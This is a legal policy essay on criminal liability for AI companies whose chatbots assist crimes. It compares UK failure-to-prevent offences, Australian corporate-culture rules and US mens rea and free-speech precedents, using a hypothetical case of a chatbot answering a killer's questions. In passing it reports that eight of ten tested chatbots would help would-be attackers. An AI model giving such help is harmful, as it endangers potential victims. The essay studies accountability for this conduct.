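British law can punish a company without finding a guilty employee. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who works for it or on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone senior knew. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A 2023 statute created a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud, with a defence of reasonable procedures. It has applied to large organisations since September 2025. In the first contested bribery trial of this kind, in 2018, a jury rejected the company's defence and convicted Skansen, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, even though it had reported the bribes itself.

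Slabe recommended an offence of this type for AI companies, but Florida could not just copy the British wording. In both offences, the criminal acts for the company and intends to benefit it or, in some fraud cases, its clients. A gunman who uses a chatbot is a customer, and his crime doesn't benefit the company. Legislators would have to make companies liable for their customers' crimes, which is a much bigger step, or treat the chatbot as the person acting for the company. They would also have to define reasonable procedures. An amendment printed in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* offers a starting list. It would have required testing the chatbot by trying to make it misbehave, moderation, procedures for escalating dangerous conversations, and written records of all this. The company in the test case had a filter and reviewers, but its backlog and the postponed fix would make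 the defence hard to prove.

Australia's Criminal Code attributes intent, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can prove this by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Under the code, culture includes a policy, a rule or a course of conduct. In the test case, prosecutors would point to the rule that a user must name a date before anyone can suspend him, and to the decision to launch before the fix. But one bad rule and one bad decision may not amount to a culture of tolerating crime. The Australian provision also covers only the mental state, so someone must still commit the criminal act on the company's behalf. Australian prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture provisions, so Florida would have few cases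 to learn from.

A Florida statute could supply the criminal act by treating whatever a chatbot writes as written by the company. Uthmeier seems drawn to this approach. He said the proposal would focus on the "actions and words" of AI systems, according to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* reports that a Shanghai court has held developers criminally liable for a chatbot's content. Such a statute would stop a company from arguing that nobody at the company wrote the answers, but it would not show what anyone intended, so legislators would also have to specify a mental state. If they required proof that a human being acted with purpose, the company in the test case would not be convicted. If they told jurors to ask what a person giving the same answers must have understood, as Ayres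 and Balkin's objective approach might suggest, it would probably be convicted.

Strict liability removes the need to prove a mental state. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces "tactics or target selection" for terrorism or real-world violence, with up to five years in prison. The clause does not mention knowledge or intent. Lord Clement-Jones, a supporter, called the proposed offences "strict" in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Their sponsor, Baroness Kidron, argued that regulation was too slow and that enforcement under Britain's Online Safety Act had so far produced one fine, of £55,000. She also said in the debate that eight of ten chatbots tested by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, would help would-be attackers. That is a good argument for acting, but it also means that most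 of the industry would have been guilty as soon as the offence took effect.

The House of Commons rejected the offences in April (Figueiredo, 2026). The final Act is set to bring chatbots under the existing rules on illegal content instead, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

The table applies each option to the test case, assuming that the answer about the exits helped the killer and that Florida would count any employee's state of mind as the company's. In the last column, the facts are the same except that the company has no filter or reviewers.

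| What the statute requires | The company in the test case | The same company with no filter or reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Belief that it is probably helping a criminal | Probably guilty, because of the reviewer's note | Not guilty, because nobody had read the chats |
| Recklessness about a known danger | Probably guilty, because of the postponed fix | Probably guilty, for the same reason |
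| Negligence | Guilty | Guilty |
| Failure to prevent, with a defence of reasonable procedures | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Intent shown by corporate culture | Uncertain | Uncertain, but the evidence is worse for the company |
| Chatbot's words count as the company's act | Depends on the mental state added | Depends on the mental state added |
| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty |

If the statute counted only senior managers' states of mind, the company would no longer be liable for the belief offence, because the reviewer was junior. It would still be liable for the recklessness offence, assuming that the head of product counts as senior. So a narrow attribution rule is less of a problem for a legislator who wants the law to cover design decisions than for one who wants it to cover decisions about individual customers.

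Suppose instead that the company had installed the fix immediately, opened the first flag within an hour and suspended the customer, but he then got his answer through a second account that nobody could have linked to him. The company would be guilty under strict liability, and possibly under the rule that treats the chatbot's words as the company's own, but innocent under every other rule in the table.

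### When a crime can do without a guilty mind

Two separate obstacles are Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post, and federal efforts to pre-empt state AI laws. Even without them, a statute at the bottom of the table would face an old presumption that crimes require a guilty mind.

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), Justice Jackson wrote for the US Supreme Court that when Congress puts a traditional crime such as theft into a statute and says nothing about intent, courts should assume that the crime still requires it. Joseph Morissette had taken rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan, flattened them and sold them for $84. He said he thought the government had abandoned them, but the trial judge told jurors that this was no defence to a charge of stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction.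 Jackson distinguished modern regulatory offences, such as those involving impure food, which often require no guilty mind but usually carry small penalties.

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found that Harold Staples's rifle could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun under federal law. Staples said it had never fired automatically for him. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun. Guns are dangerous, but millions of Americans own them lawfully, and the court thought a crime carrying up to ten years in prison was unlikely to be one of strict liability. A company suspended from doing business in Florida could make a similar argument, because chatbots are also widely used for lawful purposes and suspension is a serious penalty.

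Both decisions interpret federal statutes, so they guide judges when legislators haven't specified a mental state. If the Florida bill said only that a company is guilty when its product participates in a crime, a court following the same approach would probably read a mental state requirement into it. Legislators could try to prevent this by stating explicitly that prosecutors need not prove a mental state, but that would work only if the constitution allows it.

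Florida has tested this with its drug laws. In *Chicone v. State* (1996), the state supreme court required prosecutors to prove that a man convicted of possessing cocaine knew the substance was illegal. According to The Florida Bar, the court reasoned that felony punishment for a strict liability offence would violate due process. Legislators responded in 2002 by declaring that knowledge of a drug's illegal nature was not an element of the offence, though defendants could raise their lack of knowledge as a defence.

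Justice Canady (2012), in *State of Florida vs. Luke Jarrod Adkins, et al*, upheld the change. But Justia's *State of Florida v. Adkins* notes that prosecutors still had to prove that the defendant knew the substance was there. Only two of the seven justices joined Canady's opinion, and NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, counts at least four justices who relied partly on that remaining element. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, also stressed that Florida had made one part of the mental state a defence without abolishing the rest.

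Uthmeier's lawyers could argue that a chatbot company is like a man who knows he is carrying a packet, whether or not he knows it contains cocaine. The company knows it is running a chatbot, and the statute would excuse prosecutors from proving that it knew what the chatbot would do. But running a chatbot is a lawful business, whereas people rarely have a lawful reason to carry cocaine, which weakens the comparison. LexPlug's *State v. Adkins* summarises the decision as allowing such a statute only if it does not punish otherwise innocent or passive conduct. On that summary, a statute that punished a careful company for an answer nobody could have predicted would be vulnerable to challenge. An offence of failing to prevent crime would be safer, particularly if prosecutors had to prove that the company knew of the danger and the company had to prove that it took precautions. Florida's justices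 have already accepted a statute that makes the defendant raise part of the argument about his state of mind.

### Fault and free speech

*Adkins* was about drugs, but a chatbot produces words, and the First Amendment sometimes requires a state to prove fault before it can punish people for words, even if the legislature clearly says otherwise.

Eleazar Smith ran a bookshop in Los Angeles, where a city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book for sale even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck the ordinance down. It reasoned that a bookseller who faces jail for any obscene book on his shelves will stock only books he has read, so his customers will lose access to many lawful ones. The Court did not decide how much a bookseller must know about a book's contents to be convicted.

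A company facing strict liability for its chatbot's answers would behave like that bookseller. It could not check every answer, so it would refuse whole subjects, and hunters, crime novelists and worried parents would get nothing useful about guns. The comparison is imperfect because a company can filter answers automatically, which Smith could not do with books. But filters make mistakes, and a company that is punished only for the dangerous answers it lets through will set its filter to block far too much.

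In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness to convict someone for making threats. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, some of which frightened her badly, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Court required the state to show that he was aware others could take his messages as threats and sent them anyway. Justice Kagan explained that this requirement leaves a margin of protection so that people don't keep quiet for fear of being misunderstood. She also noted that incitement, which means urging others to immediate lawlessness, requires a more demanding mental state than threats.

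A chatbot's useful answers to a killer are not threats and are usually not incitement, so *Counterman* does not settle what Florida would have to prove. It does suggest that a negligence standard would be risky. Tennessee's phrase "reasonably should have known" is close to the standard the court rejected in that case.

The decision closest to the FSU facts is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), from the federal appeals court that covers Maryland. James Perry, a contract killer, used a manual called *Hit Man* to murder a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting. Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its argument, that it intended to help criminals and knew that some would use the book to plan murders. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect Paladin from the lawsuit on those facts. But it thought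 liability might be unconstitutional in some contexts if a publisher merely knew or foresaw that someone could misuse its information.

Prosecutors can cite *Rice* for the principle that step-by-step help with a murder isn't protected just because it is given in words. OpenAI can respond that no company will again concede what Paladin conceded. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration, but only after reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or help with particular unlawful acts. An offence that requires purpose would therefore be safe from a First Amendment challenge. An offence based on belief about a particular customer also seems defensible, because the company would be punished for continuing to help someone it thought was planning a crime, and could still answer everyone else. It is harder to predict whether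 courts would uphold an offence based on recklessness about users in general.

All of this assumes that a chatbot's answers are speech. Volokh has argued that the First Amendment protects them, largely because people have a right to receive information whatever its source. Opponents argue that the answers are more like the workings of a product, because nobody at the company chose the words or meant anything by them. The federal judge in Florida who allowed the Character AI lawsuit to proceed in 2025 accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so the ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view.

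If the statute punishes companies for their chatbots' words, as Uthmeier's phrase "actions and words" suggests, a judge may treat it as a law about speech. Florida's drafters could reduce that risk by defining the crime through what employees do, such as ignoring a warning or postponing a fix. Free-speech rules could still apply if the law's practical effect were to suppress lawful answers.

### Whether punishing knowledge discourages monitoring

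Under the standard in the table's second row, the company with a filter and a reviewer is probably guilty, while the company that never looked at its chats is innocent. The reviewer's note is the strongest evidence against the first company, even though writing it was the best thing anyone there did. If the statute created a belief offence, lawyers could advise companies to read fewer chats, or at least to write less down.

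Fortune (2026) describes a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who used Google's Gemini chatbot. The suit alleges that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and did not restrict it. If true, this looks terrible for Google, but the flags exist only because Google was monitoring the account. Early internet companies also took on more legal risk when they monitored content. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a customer's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A federal court had earlier ruled in favor of CompuServe, which did not screen its boards. Congress changed the rule in 1996, in part so that companies would not be punished for trying to moderate their sites.

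Willful blindness could apply to a manager who keeps his staff from opening accurate flags, but not to a company that never builds a filter. Legislators could write a broader rule, such as one that treats a company as knowing the contents of any flagged conversation that nobody opens within two days. That rule still wouldn't apply to a company that doesn't flag conversations.

A duty to monitor would discourage companies from avoiding liability by not looking for risks. The Lords amendments made it an offence to ignore a risk that the supplier had identified. Because that offence alone would reward suppliers for not identifying risks, the amendments also made it an offence not to assess them. Adding a similar duty would improve a recklessness offence. The head of product in the test case is exposed to liability because he read test results. Without a duty to test, another head of product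 might avoid that exposure by not ordering tests.

Monitoring would expose many private conversations to strangers, because even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless people. Companies afraid of prosecution might also pass most of the flagged conversations to the police. The Fourth Amendment poses another problem because it restricts searches by the government. Federal courts have mostly treated a company's voluntary scanning as private, but if Florida compelled the scanning, a defendant could argue that the company was searching for the state without a warrant. A judge who agreed might exclude the chats from the trial.

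Companies may monitor their services even when doing so could create evidence against them. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but does not require them to look for it. Many look anyway and send millions of reports a year. They have special reasons to do so, because software can reliably match known images and no company wants to host them. Planned violence is harder to identify, since almost anyone might ask about a shopping centre's exits. OpenAI was also scanning for violence before any state had threatened it with an offence based on knowledge, though it might have kept fewer records if one had.

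Legislators who want an offence based on belief could protect companies that act on what they find. Federal law already protects banks from lawsuits for reporting suspicious transactions to the government. A Florida statute could similarly provide that a company commits no offence if it suspends a flagged customer within a day of a reviewer's warning and refers credible threats to the police. This would give the reviewer in the test case a reason to write down what she thought, and her employer a reason to change the rule that stopped her from acting on it.
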